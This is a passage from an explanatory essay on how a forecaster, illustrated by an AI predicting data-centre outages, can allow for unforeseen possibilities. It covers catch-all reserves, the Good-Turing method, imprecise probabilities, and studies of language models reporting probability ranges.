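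Romanovskiy also considers whether we could judge unknown theories as scientists judge known ones, by their simplicity, scope and similar virtues. The philosopher Patrick Maher had suggested that we can have opinions about these virtues in advance, such as that the next theory is unlikely to be simpler than any existing one. Romanovskiy replies that scientists judge a theory's simplicity by examining its content, which they can't do for an unknown theory. As an alternative, Maher suggested asking how we would bet on whether the next theory is true. Romanovskiy says we might manage that for the next theory, but hardly for the seventh after it.

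Stanford's conclusion also doesn't directly answer the operator's question, because it concerns whether theories are true, while the operator wants to know whether something will happen. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's but changed little that an insurer would have forecast. A physicist could be 90% sure that an unknown theory will replace today's physics and still think that unknown physics has almost no chance of shutting down a data centre next year. We need a record of past outages to decide how much probability to reserve for them.

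### Counting the causes seen only once

Alan Turing found a way to use such a record while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good-Turing method* estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind as the share of items so far that are the only one of their kind. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet seen, and AI researchers have used it to explain why language models make up facts.

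Suppose the operator has records of 20 outages at similar centres, and 3 of them had causes that appear only once in the records. The estimate is 3/20, so about 15% of future outages should have causes that are not in the records.

To see why, hide one of the 20 records and ask whether its cause appears among the other 19. It doesn't if the hidden record is one of the three one-offs, and it does otherwise. Going through all 20 in turn, we meet a "new" cause three times. The algebra confirms that this is no coincidence. If cause i accounts for a fraction pᵢ of all outages, the expected number of causes that appear exactly once in n records is the sum over all causes of

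n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that an outage has a cause missing from n − 1 earlier records. The method can work for causes that nobody has identified because it doesn't require the individual values of pᵢ, or even the number of causes.

To convert a share of outages into a yearly risk, suppose the AI adds the three one-off causes to its list and trims the other figures so that the listed causes still total 10% a year. If those make up 85% of all outages, the total risk is 0.10/0.85, or about 11.8%, and the risk from unlisted causes is about 1.8%. (We still assume that at most one cause will bring the centre down in a year.) The backup would save 1.8 units on average and costs 2, so it is not quite worth buying.

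That answer could easily change, because the backup breaks even when one outage in six has an unrecorded cause. With four one-offs in 20 instead of three, the estimate rises to 20%, the yearly risk rises to 2.5%, and the backup becomes worth its price. Twenty records are too few to distinguish those cases. Still, the operator can check the records behind the 1.8% figure, whereas the AI reserved 4% without any records.

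Other formulas for novelty make the role of assumptions plainer. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a family of rules in which the chance that the next item is new equals

(αk + θ)/(T + θ),

where T is the number of items so far and k is the number of different kinds among them. A larger θ means a stronger initial expectation of novelty, and a larger α means that past novelties do more to raise the expectation of future ones. The oldest rule of this type, which Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, sets α to 0 and θ to 1. After 20 outages it gives 1/21, so the unlisted risk is only 0.5% a year. If the records contain six different causes and we choose α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the formula gives 4/21 and a yearly risk of about 2.4%. Schipper shows how to work out someone's α and θ from the bets they would make. That reveals which expectations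 a person has, but not which ones data centres deserve.

All of these methods assume that the records and the next outage are draws from the same stable source. Schipper's version is that only the pattern of repeats matters, not their order, so three outages in which the first two share a cause are as likely as three in which the last two do. If the operator has just installed a new type of battery, the next outage comes from a different source than the last 20, and the old count of one-offs may be far too low. The methods also depend on sorting causes sensibly. If an engineer describes every outage in enough detail, all 20 will be unique and the estimate will jump to 100%.

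The method gives no usable estimate for an event with no history of similar cases. The share of one-offs is 0/0 with no records, and with a single record it is always 1/1. Someone who wants to know whether the first machine of its kind will fail in an unforeseen way has nothing to count. They could count surprises among earlier inventions instead, but the answer would depend on which inventions they treated as similar. Without a record, the reserve is again a matter of judgment, and people tend to allow too little for "all other causes" when a list leaves important ones out.

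### When a new possibility turns up

Suppose the AI now reads about solar storms and adds them to its list. With a reserve of 4%, it can take the newcomer's share, say 1%, out of the reserve. That leaves 3% for whatever is still unlisted and doesn't affect the other figures. The philosopher John Earman (1992) described new theories as "shaven off" the catch-all in this way. In symbols, if the catch-all C splits into a new hypothesis N and a smaller catch-all C′, the new probabilities P⁺ satisfy

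P⁺(N) + P⁺(C′) = P(C), and P⁺(Hᵢ) = P(Hᵢ) for every hypothesis already listed.

An AI without a reserve has to make room for a new possibility by scaling down the probabilities of all the others. Giving 1% to solar storms would cut power failures from 6% to 5.94% and cooling failures from 3% to 2.97%, leaving power failures twice as probable as cooling failures. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, that becoming aware of a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Romanovskiy proves that for a forecaster with a catch-all, the rule yields exactly Earman's shaving-off. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

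Earman himself was dissatisfied with shaving off. If every discovery takes half of what remains in a 4% reserve, the first gets 2% and the fifth gets 0.125%, only because it came later. He also thought that scientific revolutions upset old beliefs too thoroughly for shaving off to work. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking shares by never giving the catch-all a definite probability, but an operator then cannot compare it with a 2% threshold.

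Other critics have attacked the fixed ratios. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, describe someone who is fairly sure he understands a situation, sees another person behaving strangely, and concludes that the other person is irrational. Then he becomes aware of something he had never considered. Even before he learns whether it is true, he knows that he didn't fully understand the situation, so he should think it more likely that the other person has a good reason. This changes the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities he already had in mind, that the other person is rational and that the other person is irrational.

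An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn helps show when ratios should stay the same. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which is 3.2 million times as likely with a careless kitchen as with a careful one. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case they would turn positive whatever she tested.

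Suppose she initially thought careful and careless kitchens equally likely, and contamination should have had a probability of 1% before the meal. Contamination makes five positives certain, so its probability is now about 98%. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule keeps the odds between "careless kitchen, sound strips" and "careful kitchen, sound strips" at 3.2 million to 1, which seems right. But positives from contaminated strips are not evidence about the kitchen, so the overall odds that the kitchen is careless fall from 3.2 million to 1 to roughly even. The rule works for hypotheses that already specify everything relevant, but fails for broader claims that the discovery affects unequally. Solar storms might be a similar case, because if the AI learns that they can also knock out the grid, it should raise the probability of power failures relative to software faults.

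In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) offers a rule that permits some of these changes. A patient thinks he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, which he had never heard of, and that the patient's tests rule out the second. The patient first divides C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each, then removes the second and rescales the rest. This gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the first variant of C. A is still twice as probable as B because the tests ruled out no part of either, but C is now less probable relative to both.

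This is ordinary Bayesian updating with one extra step, in which the patient extends his old probabilities to cover the new distinction. Piermont's rule doesn't say how to divide C between its variants. If every possibility the patient had considered is compatible with both the news and its opposite, the rule puts almost no limit on how his beliefs may change. Piermont likens such a discovery to a paradigm shift. An AI that made one would have to start again, and Romanovskiy favours the philosopher Michael Strevens's suggestion that it keep a record of all the evidence, choose new starting probabilities over the enlarged list, and apply the evidence again from the beginning.

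Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people can anticipate that they will make discoveries, even though a discovery can change their beliefs radically and unpredictably. In the 1920s Australia released a moth that successfully controlled the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Other species that Australians introduced to control pests became pests themselves. A conservationist planning another release can't list the consequences that nobody has thought of, but she can learn from that record that such releases tend to have unforeseen consequences. Steele and Stefánsson would represent her beliefs relative to the possibilities she is currently aware of, and expand that set when she discovers more. They are wary of adding a catch-all possibility because she has no idea how to specify what it contains.

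De Canson replies that ordinary Bayesianism needs no such change. Someone who can consider whether the wrapped book is a novel or a poetry collection can also consider whether it is neither, and the rules of probability already require a credence in that. When this person first hears of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as "poetry" splits in two when they learn that some poems are in prose. On this view, every discovery draws a finer distinction within possibilities one already had, and the catch-all is an ordinary, coarse proposition.

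Reserving probability for unlisted possibilities gives a simpler account of the structure of belief than its rivals do, and Steele and Stefánsson call such a model "far more elegant" than their own. It also explains why the AI was wrong to assign zero probability to an outage from an unlisted cause, even before anyone discovered a new cause. But de Canson grants that some catch-alls, like some ordinary hypotheses, are hard to assess. If her argument is right, the AI may assign a probability to "something else", but it still has to base that probability on evidence such as the count of one-offs.

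### A total without its parts

Halpern and Piermont formally describe a forecaster who knows that its list may be incomplete. Some of the situations it considers possible contain "shadow propositions", which are placeholders for facts it can't yet express. When it learns of a new fact, it can match the fact to a placeholder and update its probabilities. If a forecaster gave zero probability to anything being missing from its list, it has no placeholder to use, and their theory doesn't constrain what it should believe next.

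A forecaster may never see evidence that it needs to reserve probability for unlisted possibilities. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) contrast a governor in colonial India with a tribe that performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. The governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, people start breeding them, and the number of cobras in the city rises, so he can tell that something he hadn't considered is happening. The tribe has never skipped a day, so it never sees anything that its theory fails to explain. An AI whose centre has run smoothly for years could be in the tribe's position, which is a reason to keep a reserve even when nothing has gone wrong.

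However, a placeholder has no content, which limits its use. Schipper's forecaster can have a credence that the next item will be something new, and even that the item after that will be the same new thing, because it can refer to unknown items by when they first appear. But it cannot give a probability to a particular item that it has never conceived of. Similarly, the 1.8% for an unlisted outage is a total for everything missing from the list, and the count of one-offs doesn't show how to divide it up.

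The total is enough for the operator's original decision, because the backup works whatever the cause. Now suppose a salesman offers a device that prevents just one kind of unlisted outage, in which a new fire-suppression gas damages the disks. Since someone has now named this event, the AI can try to model it, but until it does, the reserve gives only an upper limit on the event's probability. Gas damage can't be more probable than all the unlisted causes together, so if the total is right, the device saves at most 1.8 units on average and isn't worth buying for 2. If the salesman asks for 1 unit, the AI can't tell from the reserve whether the device is worth buying, because the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1.8%.

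## The case for giving a range instead of a number

The AI could only say that the fire-suppression risk was between 0 and 1.8%, because it knew a total but couldn't divide it. Many philosophers and statisticians think people should state beliefs as ranges far more often, whenever the evidence is too limited or vague to support one number.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues against giving a range, but one of his examples makes it attractive. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. To judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, you have no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to appeal to, as you would with a coin. Thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't favour 54% over 18% or 91%. The philosopher James Joyce concludes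 that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

The unlisted outage is more like the bag than the coin. From the same 20 records, De Morgan's rule gave a yearly risk of 0.5%, the count of one-offs gave 1.8%, and the formula more responsive to past novelty gave 2.4%. An engineer who distrusts the new batteries might expect one outage in three to have an unlisted cause. The 10% risk from listed causes would then be two thirds of the total, so the unlisted risk would be 5%. An AI with no good reason to prefer one of these methods could answer "between 0.5% and 5%".

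### What the two ends mean

The statistician Peter Walley defined the ends of a range as betting prices. The *lower probability* of an event is the highest price at which you would buy a ticket that pays 1 if it happens, and the *upper probability* is the lowest price at which you would sell one. The AI, whose range for the outage is 0.5% to 5%, would buy at 0.005 or less, sell at 0.05 or more, and not trade at prices in between. Selling a ticket on the outage at 0.05 amounts to buying one against it at 0.95, so the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. The single-price betting argument is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

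Isaac Levi and Joyce start from a set of credence functions instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this set as a committee in which each member has complete and precise credences. The lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any member gives. When evidence arrives, every member updates by the usual rule. For the outage, the members might hold the probabilities given by De Morgan's rule, the count of one-offs, the third formula and the worried engineer.

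The committee members' individual probabilities contain more information than the committee's ranges. Suppose an urn has 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the committee, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. Each member's probabilities for blue and yellow add up to 2/3, but the ranges alone don't show this.

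A wide range can reflect disagreement between experts even when the AI has plenty of evidence. For example, two equally reliable engineers might study the centre for years and still disagree, with one putting the risk at 0.5% and the other at 5%.

Giving a range also doesn't add to the possibilities the forecaster considers. The gambler who has only heard of European roulette could replace 1/37 with a range for each of the 37 familiar pockets, and every probability distribution he considers would still give 00 a probability of zero. The AI can give a range for the unlisted outage only because its list already includes "something else."

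### Buying the backup with a range

The backup costs 2 units. Without it, the operator's expected loss from unlisted outages is between 0.5 and 5 units, depending on which member of the committee is right.

A cautious operator can compare the largest expected loss under each choice, which is 2 units with the backup and 5 without, and so buy the backup. Decision theorists call this rule *Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin). Levi's rule is more permissive. It allows any choice that is best under at least one probability in the range, sometimes subject to further conditions. Not buying is best at 0.5% and buying is best at 5%, so the operator may do either. A third option is to use the middle of the range, 2.75%, as a single credence. The three rules can recommend different choices as the price of the backup changes.

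| Price of the backup | Worst-case rule | Permissive rule | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | buy | buy | buy |
| 2 | buy | either | buy |
| 4 | buy | either | don't buy |
| 6 | don't buy | don't buy | don't buy |

The worst-case rule always gives an answer here, but it uses only the top of the range, so it leads to the same purchase whether the range is 0 to 5% or 4.9% to 5%. If the true risk were 1%, an operator following the rule at 500 similar centres would spend 1,000 units on backups that saved only 500.

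The permissive rule leaves the choice open when the evidence doesn't settle it, so the operator can weigh other considerations, such as budget. At a price of 2, however, the rule doesn't help the operator choose. The AI has still ruled out some mistakes, since under every member, buying the backup is the better choice at 0.4 and the worse choice at 6.

Worst-case reasoning is also different from using 5% as the probability. Suppose a bystander with no data centre can pay 2 for a ticket that pays 100 if there is an unlisted outage. Her worst case is a 0.5% risk, at which she would lose 1.5 on average, so she should decline. The operator would lose 100 in an outage, so his worst case is a 5% risk, and he should pay 2 for protection that also pays 100. Two people who shared a single credence and cared only about average returns would both pay or both decline.

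With the urn of 90 marbles, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961. No single set of credences can produce it, because the first choice requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. The worst-case rule produces both choices. Red's probability is certain to be 1/3, while blue's might be 0, and the probability of "blue or yellow" is certain to be 2/3, while that of "red or yellow" might be only 1/3. The rule makes sense of the pattern but doesn't prove it rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists think people are applying a habit that makes sense elsewhere, of suspecting that whoever offers a bet knows something they don't.

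### When the range runs from 0 to 1

A forecaster could avoid blame by giving a wide range, since it is hard to get wrong. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes testing the calibration of ranges by adding up the lower ends of all the forecasts, then the upper ends, and checking whether the number of events that happened lies between the two totals. If the AI gives 0.5% to 5% for each of 500 centres, the totals are 2.5 and 25. Fifteen unlisted outages would be consistent with its forecasts, but 30 would show that they were too low.

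If the AI had given the *vacuous range*, from 0 to 1, its answer would have been the same in most respects as declining to answer. The totals would have been 0 and 500, so no result could have counted against it. On Walley's definition, the AI would buy a ticket only if it were free and sell one only for the full prize.

Its effect on the operator depends on the decision rule. Under the permissive rule, the operator may buy or not buy at any price between 0 and 100, as if the AI had declined to answer. Under the worst-case rule, the operator should buy at any price below 100. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues point out in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) that worst-case reasoning over every possible probability distribution reduces to the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which ignores likelihood and guards against the worst outcome. An AI that meant only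 "I don't know" could therefore lead a cautious operator to pay 99 units for the backup. If the AI has no view at all, declining in words is safer than giving a range that someone may use in a formula.

### Passing up a sure gain

Elga's main objection to ranges is that there is no good account of how people should act on them. He imagines telling someone about two bets on an event H, then offering the bets one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

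Someone with a single credence in H will take A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they always take at least one. If their credence is instead a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. The permissive rule allows them to refuse each bet, and the worst-case rule, applied to one bet at a time, requires it. If they refuse both, they get nothing, when taking both would have earned them $5 for certain. The operator could make the same mistake with prices of 0.5 and 5. If a trader offered to sell an outage ticket for 2 and then buy it back for 3, the operator would refuse both offers and miss a sure profit of 1.

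Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. The midpoint rule would help in this case, but someone with a range of 10% to 80% would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens at exactly $45. He argues that if the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of 45%, it is also too vague to justify a price of $45. Another proposal is that acting narrows the range, so that someone who refuses A becomes confident enough in H to accept B. But then someone who puts on a raincoat should become more confident that it will rain, despite having learned nothing about the weather.

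People could also plan ahead, or judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, taking or refusing B has the same possible results as if nobody had offered her A. He can't see why refusing A should make it irrational to refuse B now.

Defenders of ranges have answered Elga in two ways. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that at least one imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weakened version of Elga's principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga has since acknowledged that such a rule exists. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think that a rule may permit refusing both bets, and that the rule Chandler favours gives strange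 advice elsewhere. They also point out that Elga's reasoning would prove too much, since it would show that people can always rank any two goods.

The objection does not seem very damaging for a forecaster. Elga's bettor knows that both offers are coming, so she can compare the possible combinations of bets before she starts. Taking both bets beats taking neither according to every credence in her range, so she can see that refusing both is a mistake without having a precise credence. The argument does show that someone with a range shouldn't consider related decisions one at a time, as a company might if different departments bought and sold its insurance.

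### A report that ruins a good number

Ranges can also behave oddly when evidence arrives. Suppose the AI's range for some statement X is 0 to 100%. Someone tosses a fair coin where the AI can't see it, so the AI's credence in heads is 50%. Someone who knows the result and whether X is true then tells the AI whether the two "match", which means either the coin landed heads and X is true, or it landed tails and X is false.

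If a member of the AI's committee gives X a probability of x, its credence in heads after hearing that they match is

½x / [½x + ½(1 − x)] = x.

The members' credences in X cover everything from 0 to 1, so their credences in heads now do too. If the AI hears that the coin and X don't match, each member's credence in heads becomes 1 − x, which gives the same range. Either report turns a precise 50% into a vacuous range. This is called *dilation*, and the philosopher Roger White used a version of the example in 2010 to argue against imprecise credences. The report seems irrelevant to the coin, because the AI knows nothing about X. And if the AI can foresee that its credence in heads will become vacuous, it's unclear why it should wait for the report.

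Dilation can also affect decisions. Before the report, a ticket that pays 100 on heads is a bargain at 40, but afterwards its worst-case value is zero. A worst-case reasoner who could buy the ticket only after the report would therefore pay to avoid hearing it. By contrast, single-credence theory implies that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

The usual defence is that no member of the committee has made a mistake. The report is irrelevant to the coin only for someone who thinks X is exactly 50% likely, and the AI has not committed to that. If several people with different precise credences in X heard the report, they would then disagree about the coin too, and nobody would think them unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that "match" and "don't match" leave the committee in different states, even though the range for heads is the same. This explains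 why the range widens, but it is still a problem that someone would pay not to learn a relevant fact.

The problem is worst when the range is very wide. If X were the unlisted outage, with a range of 0.5% to 5%, a match would change the probability of heads to 0.5% to 5%, and a mismatch would change it to 95% to 99.5%. Both reports would be informative, and neither would be strange. A vacuous range is dangerous partly because it can replace a good number the AI already had for another question.

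### A range that never narrows

A vacuous range has a further defect, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. Let H be the salesman's claim that the fire-suppression gas damages disks. Suppose a laboratory test gives a result with probability a if H is true and b if it isn't. A member that gave H a probability of x beforehand now gives it

ax / [ax + b(1 − x)].

Suppose a test result is 1,000 times as likely when H is true as when it is false. A range of 1% to 50% would narrow to between 91% and 99.9%. A range from 0 to 1 would stay the same, because it contains starting probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as you like. One that starts at one in a billion, for example, only rises to about one in a million. No test result can narrow this range unless that result is impossible when H is true or impossible when H is false.

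Walley accepted this. He thought vacuous ranges suited complete ignorance but were not much use in practice, and that someone who starts with a nearly vacuous range can learn normally. In one of his models, each member behaves as if it had already observed two cases, but members disagree about how many of the two were unlisted outages. Before any real data, the range for the next centre is 0 to 100%. After 15 unlisted outages at 500 centres, it is

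15/502 to 17/502,

or about 3.0% to 3.4%. The AI can learn quickly because the committee has no member stubborn enough to ignore 500 observations.

But the figure of two imaginary cases was somebody's choice, and with ten the range would be 2.9% to 4.9%. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out a dilemma for people who want their beliefs to reflect only the evidence. They can either include every credence the evidence allows and learn nothing, which is called inertia, or exclude some and go beyond the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, raises the problem of inertia against anyone who adopts ranges in order to reflect only the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences.

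The dilemma need not stop an AI whose only aim is to forecast well. It can exclude the stubborn members, say so, and check whether a different choice would change the operator's decision. After 500 centres, both choices put the whole range above 2%, so the operator should buy the backup either way. An event with no similar cases to count is harder, because the AI's range will stay wide however carefully it chose its starting point.

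Some statisticians avoid inertia by giving up Bayesian updating. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, starts from the prior answer "between 0 and 1" and reaches narrower conclusions by asking how compatible each value of the unknown quantity is with the data. He proves limits on how often the method gives misleading conclusions. He also cites Balch and colleagues (2019), who proved that methods that turn data into a single continuous probability distribution will often give high probability to some false hypotheses. These are good reasons to use ranges within a statistical model. But the basic form of Martin's method requires a model of how likely the data are for each value of the unknown quantity, and no such model exists for a cause nobody has described.

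### Grading a range

Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for honestly reporting their probability as a number. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no continuous rule that gives a single score can do the same for ranges.

Under the Brier score, an AI that reports a 2.75% chance of an outage receives a penalty of about 0.0008 if there is no outage and 0.946 if there is one. The score isn't defined for a range, so a grader has to choose both penalties for an AI that reports 0.5% to 5%.

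Suppose a generous grader sets the penalty for giving the range at 0.0005 if there is no outage and 0.94 if there is. An AI whose credence is exactly 2.75% would expect a penalty of 0.0267 for reporting it and 0.0263 for reporting the range. It would do better by pretending to be unsure, so the rule no longer rewards honest numbers. If a stricter grader chooses 0.001 and 0.95, reporting 2.75% gives a lower penalty whether or not there is an outage, so even an AI that is honestly unsure should report the number. If the penalties are the same as those for 2.75%, the AI gains nothing by giving the range. Every other pair of penalties either gives an AI with a single credence a reason to report the range, or lets some number do at least as well whether or not there is an outage.

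In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem against Joyce. He holds that credences are rational because of how close they are to the truth, and that they should sometimes be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that he has to give up one of these claims if no score for closeness to the truth can favour an honest range.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) found a way around the theorem in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* by involving the person who will use the forecast. They argue that a forecaster with a range can't tell which report will score best because each credence in the range gives a different expected score. The user can help by explaining how they will turn the range into a decision, for instance by averaging it or taking the worst case. But a forecaster who knows the exact rule can exploit it. For example,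 an AI has no reason to report the bottom of its range honestly if the user will look only at the top.

Singh and colleagues therefore have the user tell the AI only how likely each scoring rule is to be used, then score the forecast by a rule drawn at random. For example, the user could toss a coin to decide whether to apply the Brier score to the top or the bottom of the range. The AI then has to report both ends honestly if it judges its expected score by whichever end the coin selects. If the user and the AI don't communicate at all, the impossibility returns.

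This solves the problem of honesty, but it needs more cooperation than an ordinary scoring rule. It also doesn't ensure that the range is good. An AI that believes the probability is between 0.5% and 5% can say so without penalty, even if it has no sound basis for either end.

### Asking language models for ranges

*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can give useful ranges when asked. One prompt asks for the smallest probability the model considers plausible for each candidate answer and the largest it considers defensible. The smallest probabilities must add up to no more than 1 across the answers. Another method asks several models, or the same model several times, for a single probability and uses the smallest and largest responses as the range.

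A third prompt asks for a *possibility score* between 0 and 1 for each answer, including an answer that is not on the list. For the outage, an AI could give a power failure 1, a cooling failure 0.6 and "none of the above" 0.8. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so including "none of the above" doesn't lower the others, whereas a reserve has to take its probability from the other answers. But a possibility score is at best an upper limit on a probability. With a power failure at 1, a score of 0.8 for "none of the above" is compatible with any probability from 0 to 80%, so the operator still couldn't compare it with 2%.

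Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini work out from examples how a word's letters had been changed. They made some of these artificial tasks ambiguous by randomly putting letters in lower case, so that several answers were correct. As this ambiguity increased, the model's ordinary statements of confidence became less certain, but the widths of its ranges hardly changed. When the researchers gave it more examples, up to 80, it made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed, but the uncertainty in its ordinary statements stayed high. The ranges therefore separated uncertainty that more evidence could resolve, as with the urn of unknown proportions, from uncertainty that it couldn't, as with the fair coin.

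They then gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro factual questions from MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice, and from MAQA and AmbigQA, which are open-ended. For this test they used only questions with one right answer, took 200 from each collection, and ran each experiment five times. They measured the chance that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

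| Questions and model | Ordinary confidence | Range | Possibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| MAQA, GPT-5 | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.723 |
| MAQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5 | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.678 |

Ranges had the best average rank of the ten methods compared. The other methods included asking the model to reason first and measuring how much its answers varied when asked repeatedly. The improvement over ordinary confidence is clear for Gemini, but for GPT-5 it is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

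The possibility scores are the most relevant to an unlisted event, but their results are less encouraging. They did better than ordinary confidence on multiple-choice questions, where the list of answers is complete. They did worse in three cases out of four on open-ended questions, where the model has to list the answers itself and may leave out the right one.

None of these tasks involved an off-model event. One of the ambiguous questions asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, and the model can list both defensible answers, England and Wales. In the letter puzzles, the model learns a rule from more and more examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect ambiguity if the model fails to recognise the alternative answers. For the same reason, a model that omitted solar storms could still give a narrow range for every cause of an outage it included.

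### Using ranges to decide when to answer

A range can also determine whether a model should commit to a single answer. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin fine-tuned five versions of a small language model on the same data, with different settings and samples, and treated them as a committee. The system commits to an answer only if the bottom of that answer's range is above the top of every other answer's range. Otherwise it returns all the answers still in contention. If the committee gives one answer 50% to 70% and another 20% to 40%, the system commits to the first. If the second answer's range is 20% to 55%, it returns both.

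With three different base models, the system committed to an answer on 73–91% of multiple-choice questions and was right on 89–98% of those. In one collection, the researchers then swapped the supporting fact supplied with each question for a wrong one. The commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, but the answers the system still committed to stayed accurate. The effect was much larger for open-ended questions about a passage, where supplying the wrong passage cut the rate from 31–48% to 4–8%.

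The larger fall comes from how the system handles answers it hasn't listed. It can't list every sentence a model might produce, so it calculates how much probability each member gives to all the missing ones. It then adds that amount to the upper probability of every listed answer, as if all the missing sentences might support it. When the passage is wrong, the members spread their probability over many unlisted answers, so the ranges widen and overlap, and the system stops committing to an answer. The added probability acts as a reserve that makes the forecaster more cautious without anyone having to say what it contains. This works because the members give the missing sentences some probability, which the system can calculate by subtraction.

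With the same ranges, the user can choose how heavily to penalize a mistake. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −κ and declining scores 0, the worst-case rule is to answer only when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). That threshold is 50% when κ is 1 and 90% when κ is 9. An outage forecaster could use the same rule to decide whether to name a cause, but only if it had a trustworthy lower probability.

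Agreement within the committee doesn't guarantee a sound answer. In one test, the system based on Gemma-2-9B committed to an answer on 97% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones, because all five members had learned to refuse harmful requests. Refusing was right, but the result shows that commitment measures how much the members agree, whatever the reason. Five versions of one model, trained on the same data, could all overlook the same cause of outages and agree just as firmly.

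One way to reduce this risk is to make the range depend on how familiar the case is. Löhr and colleagues widen a prediction's range when few of the training examples resemble the case at hand, even if the model itself is confident. An AI using this method might widen its ranges for power and cooling failures at a centre with a new type of battery, because few centres in its records resemble it. But the method needs a fixed list of outcomes, so it can't produce a range for a cause missing from the list.

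## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Even a loose range is a claim about likelihood. Some economists and planners think forecasters often have no grounds for making one, and would be more useful describing several possible futures and helping people prepare for them. On this view, the AI should tell the operator how an unlisted outage might unfold and which plans would cope with it, without giving a percentage.

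The English economist G. L. S. Shackle defended an early version of this position in the mid-twentieth century. He objected that probabilities have to add up to 1 over a complete list of outcomes, and that someone making a one-off decision has no such list. He suggested rating each outcome by how surprising it would be. These ratings, like the possibility scores that Yang and colleagues tried on language models, don't have to add up to a fixed total, but the operator can't compare them with 2%.

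The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived the case in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). One of their examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. His advisers' probabilities that bin Laden was there ranged from below 50% to 95%, and Obama concluded that it was a coin flip. Kay and King take him to have meant that he didn't know and had to decide anyway. In such cases, they recommend asking "What is going on here?", forming the best explanation of the facts, and choosing a plan that would hold up even if that explanation were wrong. But Obama would hardly have ordered the raid if he had thought the chance was 1 in 1,000. He didn't need an exact probability because the raid seemed worth the risk anywhere in his advisers' range.

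Whether a forecaster should withhold a probability also depends on the event. A 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site, proposes that an event is an unknown unknown if nobody can define a bet on it. The operator can define a bet on an outage from any unlisted cause, but not on a particular cause that no one has thought of. By this test, the AI has a reason to withhold a probability for the particular cause, but not for an outage from any unlisted cause.

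The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, went further in 2000, describing uncertainty due to omissions as "in principle, non-quantifiable". That is too strong as a general rule, since the count of one-offs quantifies omissions when there are enough similar cases. The claim is more convincing for the world economy in 2100, which has no similar cases to count.

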